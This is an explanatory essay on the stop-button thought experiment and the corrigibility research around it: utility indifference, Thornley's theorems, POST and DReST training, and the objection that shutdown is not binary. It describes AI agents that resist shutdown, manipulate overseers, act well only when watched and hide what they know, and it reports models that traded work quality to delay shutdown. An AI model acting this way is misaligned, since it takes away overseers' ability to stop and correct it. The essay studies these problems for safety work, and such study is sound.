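# The Stop-Button Thought Experiment and the Objection That Shutdown Is Not a Binary Choice

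## The stop-button scenario and what it is meant to show

The stop-button scenario is a thought experiment in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. A robot has a goal and a button that turns it off, and the puzzle is why the robot would let anyone press it. Researchers and teachers use the scenario to introduce corrigibility, a system's disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown without deceiving its overseers or disabling the means of correction. Overseers are the people or bodies entitled to stop or correct the system.

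Robert Miles, a science communicator who specialises in AI safety, gave the best-known version of the scenario in *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017), a video on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. The video had more than 1.1 million views when users of OpenAI's community forum discussed it in a thread, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*.

### Tea, a baby and a button

The owner of a robot with general intelligence, meaning that it can plan and act across everyday life and not only in a narrow domain such as chess, wants a cup of tea. The owner has told the robot exactly what a cup of tea is and nothing else. A baby is in the way. The owner sees the danger and rushes to press the stop button, but the robot fights the owner off because it cannot bring the tea if it is switched off. One viewer wrote bluntly in a Boing Boing forum thread, *How to solve the artificial intelligence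 "stop button" problem*, that the robot crushes the baby. When Miles retold the story on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he replaced the baby with a vase but kept the logic the same.

That logic rests on a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent can then be described as choosing the action with the highest expected number. In Miles's very simple example on the podcast, worlds with a cup of tea on the desk score one and all others score zero. The rule leaves out the baby, so harming the baby does not lower the robot's score. The robot needs no malice and no fear of death. Byford and Miles (2021), in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, also discuss an even simpler agent, the thermostat. If someone warms the room past its setting, it turns on the air conditioning, so it "will fight you, in a sense".

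Miles acknowledges that this is an idealisation. He told Clearer Thinking that "nothing in the real world actually behaves this way," but added that much thinking about AI systems relies on the simplification.

Miles argues that a robot run by a general AI system is harder to switch off than ordinary software because the system can take its off switch into account. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays the board game Go better than any human, but it can consider only moves on the Go board, none of which involve its off switch. A general system acts in the same world as its owner, so it can plan around the owner pressing the button as it would around any other obstacle.

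### Four attempts to repair the button

Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a machine-made summary of the 2017 video, lists the repairs that Miles tries and rejects. To illustrate why they fail, suppose that tea is worth 10 points to the robot, and that it loses 1 point for the effort of making tea, 1 for blocking a human, and 0.1 for pressing its own button.

**If the button is worth nothing**, shutdown scores 0. Suppose the robot has already made the tea and is carrying it to the desk when the owner lunges for the button. Blocking the owner yields 10 − 1 = 9 and giving way yields 0, so the robot blocks. If it still has to make the tea, blocking yields 8, which is still better than 0.

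If shutdown scores 10, the same as tea, the robot has no reason to resist being shut down. But it also has no reason to make tea, because making tea yields 10 − 1 = 9, while pressing its own button yields 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The robot therefore turns itself off as soon as the owner first turns it on.

A commenter in the Boing Boing thread complained that Miles had assumed, without saying so, that the robot prefers whatever is "quick, easy". The objection is partly right, since a robot that gave no weight to time or effort would be indifferent between making tea for a reward of 10 and pressing the button for the same reward. But a small difference in reliability is enough to break the tie. If tea-making succeeds 95 percent of the time, its expected value is 9.5 even when effort doesn't count, while pressing a button within arm's reach almost always works, so its expected value is close to 10.

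A compromise value for shutdown doesn't help much either. Once the tea is made and the owner is lunging for the button, the robot blocks the owner if shutdown is worth less than 9. At the outset, with nobody near, it presses the button itself if shutdown is worth more than 9.1. It does neither only between those values, and that range exists only because blocking loses the robot 1 point. If blocking lost it 0.5 points instead, the robot would block at any value below 9.5, and no value would prevent both behaviors.

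Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved the general result behind this. They modelled an agent that acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts once more. If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the agent will pay to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will pay to bring the press about. The threshold below which it interferes works out as

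V − (C × L) ÷ R

where V is what the goal is worth after paying for the interference, C is the cost of interfering, L is the chance that the programmers would have left the button alone anyway, and R is how far the interference reduces the chance of a press. With an owner who is certain to press and a block that is certain to work, L is 0, R is 1 and the threshold is 9, as in the tea case. With an owner who would press only half the time, it is 9 − (1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 8. A robot that may well escape the press anyway has less reason to pay for a fight.

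The four researchers also noted that as manipulation gets easier, the agent's utility from being shut down must come closer to exactly matching its utility from continuing. That balance shifts as the agent works, because its prospects change. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery has a great deal to lose from being shut down. Utility indifference is an attempt to keep the balance exact by adjusting the agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the button press.

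**Only a human can press it.** If the button is out of the robot's reach, the robot can't turn itself off, but it gains just as much from a press, so it tries to get a person to press the button. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, and lunging at the baby convincingly enough to frighten the owner into pressing the button subtracts 0.5. Shutdown is then worth 9.5 to the robot, against 9 for tea. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, since the agent might deliberately do harm to persuade its programmers to act.

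If shutdown is worth little to the robot, it has an incentive to avoid being shut down by behaving well while somebody is watching. It steps round the baby, the owner relaxes, and it goes back to the direct route once the button can no longer stop it. According to Summify, Miles compares this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in the test and exceeded them on the road. This is worse for an overseer than open resistance, because good behaviour in a trial becomes weak evidence of how the robot will behave afterwards.

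A robot that does not know about the button cannot plan around it, but keeping the robot ignorant is difficult. A system that understands people well enough to be useful can work out that people who build powerful machines tend to fit them with off switches. Once it suspects that it has one, it again faces a choice between 9 and 0, and it has a further reason to hide what it has guessed. Even while the secret lasts, the robot cannot report that the button is broken.

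One viewer in the Boing Boing thread proposed a further patch, in which any recognised attempt to press the button would reduce the value of tea to zero. Another replied that the robot would then press the button itself, but it would lose 0.1 by doing so and gain nothing. Once the owner lunges, blocking yields −1, so the robot gives way as hoped. Before the lunge, however, tea is still worth 10, so the robot has an incentive to lock the kitchen door. It also has an incentive to avoid looking at the owner, since only an attempt that it recognises counts.

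Soares and colleagues reject penalties of this kind in general. A penalty leaves the original incentive in place and rewards the agent for finding a way to act on it that the penalty doesn't cover. They remark that nobody fixes a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a system that doesn't have the incentive in the first place. Five months later, Miles presented a more hopeful proposal in Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?* (2017).

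### Why the goal hardly matters

Making tea is an implausible purpose for a superhuman robot. Partway through his conversation with Clearer Thinking, Miles says he does not like the example and switches to a company that tells an AI system to maximise the balance of a bank account. The same argument applies, because a system that is switched off cannot earn money any more than it can make tea.

The general claim is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early statement of it. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, not an urge or feeling.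 An unsigned FAQ on Miles's video, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, quotes a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The FAQ adds that a parent who cared nothing for their own life would still resist a killer, because a dead parent cannot protect a child.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the arguments for this claim "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to supply formal models. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he grants that survival helps with a wide range of goals taken one at a time, but points out that an agent may have several. It might care about tea and also about what its owner prefers. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on what else it values and how much, which the thesis alone does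 not specify.

Suppose the robot in the tea example also loses 10 by overriding its owner's wishes. Blocking now yields 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, so the robot allows the shutdown. Instrumental convergence therefore establishes that an agent will have a reason to resist shutdown when nothing in its utility function outweighs that reason, not that every capable agent will resist. People still disagree about whether designers can reliably supply something that outweighs it, given what Soares and colleagues say about penalties and loopholes. Miles's example cannot settle this because his robot has only one goal.

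### Corrigibility, interruptibility and the shutdown problem

Miles had a hand in the vocabulary as well. In 2014 he suggested the word "corrigible" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four researchers who then introduced it in the 2015 paper. Soares and colleagues list four things that a corrigible system must do at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
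2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Only the first of these is directly about obeying the button. A robot could stop promptly every time and still lie about what it had been doing, or leave a broken button unrepaired. The AI safety researcher Max Harms makes the same distinction in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, where he says that a corrigible agent can be shut down, but so can many things that are not corrigible.

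Interruptibility is a more modest property, with no requirements about honesty or repairs. A system is interruptible if people can stop or override it while it is running and it does not come to seek or avoid the interruption. For example, a cleaning robot whose owner halts it every afternoon is interruptible if it does not learn from this to hide after lunch or stay near the switch.

The shutdown problem is the task of designing a useful agent that shuts down when told to. Thorstad sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's compact 2024 formulation as three conditions. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise it pursues its goals competently. The competence condition makes the task hard, because an agent that does nothing useful could meet the other two. A robot that refuses to be stopped fails to solve the problem,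 as does one that turns itself off on arrival.

Soares and colleagues had a longer list of five conditions, including one requiring any agents the system builds to obey shutdown commands. Nayebi (2026) still uses much the same conditions. Thorstad instead loosens Thornley's version. He refers to a shutdown request, which need not come through a button, and ties the conditions to particular circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions were about to lead to catastrophe would do well to encourage its own shutdown.

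### What the scenario takes for granted

Five assumptions give Miles's story its force.

The robot has a fixed utility function from the start, and it does not treat the owner's dash across the room as evidence of what the owner wants.

The stop-button scenario has only one machine, so the question of what happens to copies of the robot or to other devices it controls does not arise. Soares and colleagues raise this question with the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Under their version of utility indifference, that agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

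The scenario has one button with two states, and the formal literature often keeps this feature. For instance, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown as a variable that equals 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it does not.

In the stop-button scenario, the owner presses the button once, the robot shuts off immediately, and the danger is over. Users in the OpenAI forum thread thought of a case where this fails, in which somebody switches off a robot paramedic while it is giving CPR. Soares and colleagues concede the general point, writing that it is "quite complicated" to define what it means for a sufficiently intelligent agent to shut down.

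Finally, the scenario assumes that the robot can interfere with its shutdown. This assumption matters most for deciding which real systems the scenario describes. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to stop when someone presses a button. The problem begins with agents that can consider disabling the shutdown code, physically guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without one.

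The binary-choice objection is that the scenario wrongly allows only two states, on and off, and only two responses from the machine, complying and fighting. Operators of real systems also pause, restrict, roll back and restart them, and a machine that accepts one of these measures might still resist another.

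## The case for studying shutdown with a simple button

Researchers use the two-state button to isolate one difficulty, the agent's incentive to interfere, though they know that real machines stop in more than two ways. In the simple model, the button always works, the signal always gets through, and the designers have already settled what counts as shutting down. If the agent still interferes, the cause has to be what it stands to gain or lose from a press, rather than a loose wire or a slow operator.

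Soares and colleagues stressed that they did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents. They called shutdown "a brute form of correction" and wanted a "small, formalized model" in which to study corrigibility more generally. The model assumes that shutdown has already been defined, which they found very hard to do. This makes their negative results stronger, because a design that fails with a definition supplied is unlikely to do better without one. Positive results are weaker evidence, since a design that works in the model may still fail once somebody has to write the definition.

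Thornley (2024) isolates the incentive in a similar way in *The shutdown problem*. He supposes that the button always works and stays under human control, and that the agent always stops when someone presses it. People could then stop the agent, so the remaining question is whether a capable agent would leave the button in that condition.

An agent that always did what people wanted would leave the button alone, but Thornley thinks such agents could be hard to build. The button is there in case the designers get the agent's goals wrong. It would also help if people changed their minds after building an agent to serve their earlier wishes.

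### Two utility functions and a correction

In the 2015 model, the agent acts once before the button may be pressed and once after. Soares and colleagues give it two utility functions. U_N covers normal operation, when the button has not been pressed, and is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals. The programmers want a button because they assume U_N may contain mistakes. U_S applies if the button is pressed and rewards shutting down.

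As the tea robot showed, an agent built this way will steer towards whichever branch is worth more. Utility indifference adds a correction, f, to the shutdown branch. The version that Soares and colleagues examine is a variation on a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of the four. Write a₁ for the agent's first action, o for what it observes and a₂ for its second action. Its utility is then

U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

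U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

and E stands for the expected value, given the agent's first action and whether a press follows. The first term of f compensates the agent for everything that it would have achieved without a press. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from the shutdown branch.

Suppose the tea robot expects a utility of 9 if it makes the tea and 8 if it also spends effort obstructing its owner. After a button press, U_S is 1 if the robot stops and 0 if it carries on.

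If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 9 − 1 = 8. The robot gets 9 if nobody presses the button, and 1 + 8 = 9 if somebody presses it and the robot stops. If it obstructs the owner, f is 8 − 1 = 7, and it gets 8 whether or not somebody presses the button. Obstruction therefore leaves the robot one point worse off, however likely a press is. If the robot has left the button alone, it still prefers to stop after a press, because stopping yields 9 and carrying on yields 0 + 8 = 8. The correction f cannot affect that choice, because it depends only on what the robot did before the press.

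Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent in their model shuts down after a press and will not give up any U_N, however little, just to change the probability of a press.

### Why the correction was not enough

*Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says that an agent should neither prevent nor cause a button press, and should also want to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself. The correction completely fails to meet this last requirement.

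To see why, suppose the robot sends a motorised trolley to fetch the milk. Connecting the trolley to the stop button takes a little effort, which subtracts 0.01 points. The designers care a lot about this connection, so U_S subtracts 1,000 points if pressing the button stops the robot but leaves the trolley running.

With the trolley connected, the robot gets 8.99 whether or not anybody presses the button. With the trolley unconnected, it gets 9 if nobody presses. If somebody does, U_S is 1 − 1,000 = −999, but the correction is 9 − (−999) = 1,008, so the total is still 9. Because the correction cancels the whole penalty, the robot leaves the trolley unconnected to gain 0.01, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million.

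The same arithmetic applies to the robot's own button and any hardware or code that the robot adds later. Soares and colleagues thought this fault was hard to repair because it comes from the balancing. They wanted an agent that works exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button, and a U_N-maximiser places no value on the button. Telling the agent to protect the button above all else would be no better, since it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles.

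A related problem is that the corrected agent plans as if nobody will press the button. The correction makes a press worth whatever the agent expects to get without one, so its plans account only for the case without a press. It has no reason to arrange its work so that a sudden stop would be harmless.

The correction that makes shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing also gives it a reason to have its button pressed after bad luck. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value from just watching is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction raises the value of the shutdown branch to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm,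 although this doesn't change the chance of tails.

An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that people press the button for it. Conversely, if people tend to shut the agent down after good news as measured by U_N, the agent has a reason to change that habit. Soares and colleagues compared this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". They hoped the problem might be removed by having the agent reason about what its actions cause and not merely what they are evidence for, but they left that to later work.

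The best argument for the toy model is that each failure appears even with a perfect button and a perfect definition of shutdown, and can be traced to the correction term with a few lines of arithmetic. In a full-scale robot, a trolley's failure to respond to the button would have looked like a wiring fault.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley wanted results for a wider class of agents, and he wanted to know which assumptions a designer would have to violate to avoid those results. He describes agents by their preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

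The setting for his First Theorem is a moment at which the agent has three options. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it believes that the probability of a press is g. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f. Or it can try to Cause one, which raises the probability to h. (Thorstad calls this last option Press.) In symbols, 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

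1. Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available (Option Set Independence).
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would choose next in each case (Backward Induction).
3. It does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).
4. It does not mind probability moving between outcomes that it regards as equally good (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
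5. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z (Transitivity).
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them that gives X a higher probability (Better Chances).

Let P be the future in which the button goes down and U the future in which it does not. The agent's three options are then

Prevent = fP + (1 − f)U

Leave = gP + (1 − g)U

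Cause = hP + (1 − h)U

An agent that prefers U to P will choose Prevent, because Prevent makes U most likely. An agent that prefers P to U will choose Cause. Suppose the probability of a press is 10 percent under Prevent, 50 percent under Leave and 90 percent under Cause, and that U is worth 9 and P is worth 0. Prevent is then worth 8.1, Leave 4.5 and Cause 0.9. Thornley's proof depends only on how the agent ranks U and P, not on these numbers. Thorstad disputes the third assumption, arguing that an agent's preferences may change once somebody has asked it to stop.

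This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P, so it matters how often an agent will prefer one to the other. Thornley's Second Theorem concerns agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and also Completeness. Given any two lotteries, a complete agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. If it has no preference between X and Y, anything better than X must also be better than Y.

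Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can run for a short or long time and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it must generally prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in the short run to 2 in the long one, and 3 in the short run to 1 in the long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

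So far, interfering with the button has cost nothing. In reality it takes time and resources, and one might hope that this alone would put the agent off. Thornley's Third Theorem shows why that hope is weak for a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for more later. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for achieving i at one step and j at a later one, and let ≻ mean "preferred to". Leaving out any steps before, between and after, the agent is patient in Thornley's sense if

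⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

The agent gives up e now to gain k times e later, and it turns down an extra e now if that means losing l times e later. In ⟨i, shutdown⟩, somebody presses the button before the later step. If the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, then by Transitivity it also prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would sacrifice e to avoid the press. If it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩, it would sacrifice e to bring the press about. If it is indifferent, both results follow, so indifference does not solve the problem.

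Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes only modest patience. It would then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second, and a more patient agent would give up more.

Thornley worries about this trade-off. A useful agent has to distinguish better results from worse ones, which gives it more preferences about when it stops. It also has to plan ahead, which makes it willing to sacrifice more to act on those preferences. Designers could make the agent impatient, but the more impatient it was, the less useful it would be, and they would have to ensure that interfering with the button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

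They could also train the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that anyone could tell what the agent had learned from this training. It might learn not to block a person's path to the button but still be willing to build a decoy button or make threats. Even a general aversion to interfering might be too weak if the agent met an opportunity much larger than any in training.

### How far Thornley's model is binary

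Part of the binary-choice objection does not apply to this model. The agent has three options, one of which is to seek a shutdown. The probabilities of a button press can take any values that keep the options in the right order, so an agent can choose Prevent without resisting openly or even succeeding. For example, a robot chooses Prevent if it answers its owner's questions slowly and this lowers the probability of a press from 50 to 45 percent. The Third Theorem also covers timing, since the agent compares shutting down at a given step with continuing.

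In Thornley's First Theorem, the agent makes its choice and then either keeps running or shuts down immediately and completely. The model has no state in which the agent runs more slowly or loses a single permission. The objection that it reduces everything to on and off is therefore fair about the stop, but not about the agent's response.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

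For each of his assumptions, Thornley asked whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether doing so would help. He found none for which both answers were clearly yes. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead. An agent with Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence, but that brings back the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley decided to explore violating Completeness.

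An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two things without regarding them as equal. Someone who cannot choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a pilot will probably still be undecided if the pilot's job pays ten euros more a year. If they had regarded the two jobs as exactly equal, the extra ten euros would have made them choose the pilot's job.

The resulting proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A fact-finder that satisfies POST prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but it has no preference between any short run and any long one. It therefore has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that caused trouble. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that preferences between trajectories of the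 same length make the agent useful, while the lack of preferences across lengths should keep it from using resources to resist shutdown.

Thornley has argued that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a property called Neutrality. A neutral agent never pays a cost merely to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a stronger version, Neutrality+. For two lotteries X and Y that give some probability to the same lengths, the agent chooses X if

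Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the value of X if the run has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. This resembles ordinary expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. The agent acts roughly as a person would who was certain that nothing they did could change when they would die.

For example, an agent might have a 65 percent chance of early shutdown, in which case its work will score 3, and a 35 percent chance of late shutdown, in which case its work will score 9. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75 percent, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so an agent that maximises the expected score writes it. A neutral agent does not, because the script makes its work worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

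Neutrality does not settle what the agent does when it can influence its shutdown without giving anything up. In the discussion below *Towards shutdownable agents*, a contributor concedes that POST alone does not rule out building other agents if that looks worthwhile at every possible trajectory length. The contributor adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to keep such a project secret, so people would probably notice it. Soares and colleagues wanted a stronger assurance, that the agent would build only helpers that obey shutdown commands.

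### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned POST into something that designers can train. Their method is a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times, cannot remember earlier rounds, and earns less for repeating a length that it has already chosen often. In the version that Cullen and colleagues use, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

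λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here i is the round number, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in the first round. In the second round, the multiplier is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for another short run and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, for a long one. An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing between them at random with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can.

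In the experiments, neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice. Usefulness is how much the agent collects, on average, as a share of what was available in a run of the length it chose.

The 2024 experiment used very simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board of squares with coins and walls. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, asked whether the behaviour would carry over to boards the agent had never seen. Each board had a button that delayed shutdown. The team trained neural-network agents on 976 boards with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality, while DReST agents scored about 0.75 with PPO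 and 0.77 with A2C.

The DReST agents were also more useful on the new boards, which surprised the team. They scored 0.74 with either algorithm, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents did better on the training boards. The team suspects that random choices kept the DReST agents from learning the training boards too closely.

When *Towards shutdownable agents* came out in April 2026, the team reported a neutrality of 0.96 and perfect usefulness for language models. In October the team found that the order of the answer options had partly driven these results, and it reran the tests with larger models, shuffled options and brief reasoning before each answer. In the updated paper, four models trained with DReST scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary training. Because the team estimated each score from only eight answers,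 even a perfectly random chooser would average about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

Those figures come from questions in which the model picks a shutdown time and a quality of work. A harder test checks whether the models are neutral in situations with uncertain outcomes, which did not appear in their training. The team used 500 questions like the one about the script, in which delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each shutdown time. It also wrote 300 in which the expected gain was small. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model accepted a lower score at each shutdown time to influence its shutdown. A fully neutral model's percentage would be 0.

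| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved all four models in the right direction, but on the main test each still gave something up to influence its shutdown in about two thirds or more of its answers. The training clearly taught the models to vary their choice of length, but it only partly stopped length from mattering to their decisions, as the theory requires.

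Some of the improvement could be noise, because a model that answered at random would influence shutdown half the time. But Qwen and Granite did so less than 50 percent of the time on the small-gain questions, which randomness alone cannot explain. Gemma and gpt-oss did not fall below 50 percent, so the evidence that their improvement is more than noise comes from control questions. When influencing shutdown improved the work at some shutdown time and worsened it at none, DReST models still influenced shutdown in 95 to 100 percent of answers. When it lowered both the expected score and the score at each time, they did so in only 3 to 8 percent. Random answering would have moved both figures much closer to 50 percent. The team wrote the small-gain questions after noticing that DReST worked best where the gain was low, so these questions follow up a pattern in the data and do not test an independent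 prediction.

All of these models chose from a written list, and nobody shut any of them down. The team plans to test agents that operate computers and web browsers. It has not yet tested whether designers can instil POST more reliably than good goals, which is the assumption that makes POST attractive as a failsafe. The argument for that assumption is that anyone can observe how long an agent ran and reward it accordingly, whereas it is much harder to check whether its goals are good.

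### Thorstad's charge about performance

Thorstad argues that POST has too large a downside even if the training works. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and an agent with no preference about length ignores this. He compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases they would rather have kept their money, so they shouldn't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying affects whether they go to jail.

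Suppose a short run on a board yields a coin worth 2, and pressing the delay button gives access to a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the distant coin is worth 1,000, the neutral agent averages 501. With two possible run lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half of the value it could have collected, but there is no limit to how large that loss can be. Both agents receive a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

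Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer runs, and they regard agents with such preferences as liable to resist shutdown. The charge is also limited because, in their theory, the agent picks a length at random only where it can choose the length outright, as on the training boards. Where shutdown is uncertain, a neutral agent takes the probabilities as given and works as well as it can. In the script example, it gets 5.10 instead of 5.50, about 7 percent less.

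That reply works only while the stakes are similar at both shutdown times. If late shutdown allowed work scoring 90 and the script still lowered the score by 2 points, the neutral agent's expected score would be 33.45 when it could have been 66.25. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies outside the gridworld. Neutrality discourages ordinary upkeep as well as resistance to shutdown. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral cleaning robot would not interrupt its work to recharge just to run longer. An overseer can still recharge the robot or give it more time, so the loss is greatest where no overseer is present to decide.

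Thorstad accepts that some safety measures are worth a loss of performance. He doubts this one is, because he thinks the arguments for catastrophic shutdown resistance are incomplete. A designer who found those arguments convincing could agree with his arithmetic and still accept the loss. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in the everyday sense. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by training agents for Neutrality directly and measuring how much they achieve overall, regardless of run length.

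## The case that shutdown is not a binary choice

The binary-choice objection appears to have no canonical statement. Different critics supply different parts of it, because the stop-button scenario makes four simplifications at once:

1. The signal is either on or off.
2. The effect is that the machine is either running or not running.
3. The machine responds by either complying or fighting.
4. There is one overseer, one machine and one moment at which the button matters.

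A designer could drop any one of these and keep the rest. For example, a factory might have a single on-off button that starts an hour-long wind-down. A robot might have a dial with ten speeds and still resist anyone who tried to lower its speed.

The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, disputes the assumptions that a stop signal is either on or off, that a machine is either running or not running, and that one overseer faces one machine. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, dispute the assumption that shutdown happens at a single moment. Steve Newman's essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* disputes it too, and also points out that a widely used AI system exists in many copies. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about what makes a whole system hard to stop. None of these works develops the objection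 to assuming that the machine can only comply or fight, though Perez's examples are relevant to it.

The popular version of the objection is vaguer. In the 2017 Boing Boing thread *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, one commenter complained that Miles's worries all concerned "oversimplified ways we would never do things". Another replied that tea was obviously a stand-in for a much more complex and useful goal. That is a good defence of simplifying the goal, but it doesn't justify simplifying the button. A thought experiment can leave out details that would not change its result. A longer list of chores would not change the result here, because the robot can't do any of them when it is switched off. But the result might not survive a more realistic account of stopping.

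### What "kill switch" leaves out

Legislation now uses the vocabulary of buttons and switches. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or something similar, and an AI Kill Switch Act has been before the US Congress since July 2026. Perez argues that this vocabulary wrongly makes stopping look purely mechanical, and also binary, as if one act took a machine from running to not running. He thinks of stopping as an institutional practice, with rules about who acts, on what grounds, and who is responsible if the stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be a mistake.

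He examines four aspects of any such practice: technical affordances (what people can interrupt, and whether the interruption itself could do harm), interruption authority (who may interrupt), epistemic triggers (what evidence justifies interrupting), and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing the decision).

In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The order called for a partial stop, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic clearly could cut off access, but the two sides disagreed about who should decide, on what evidence, and whose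 judgement of the models' safety should prevail. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

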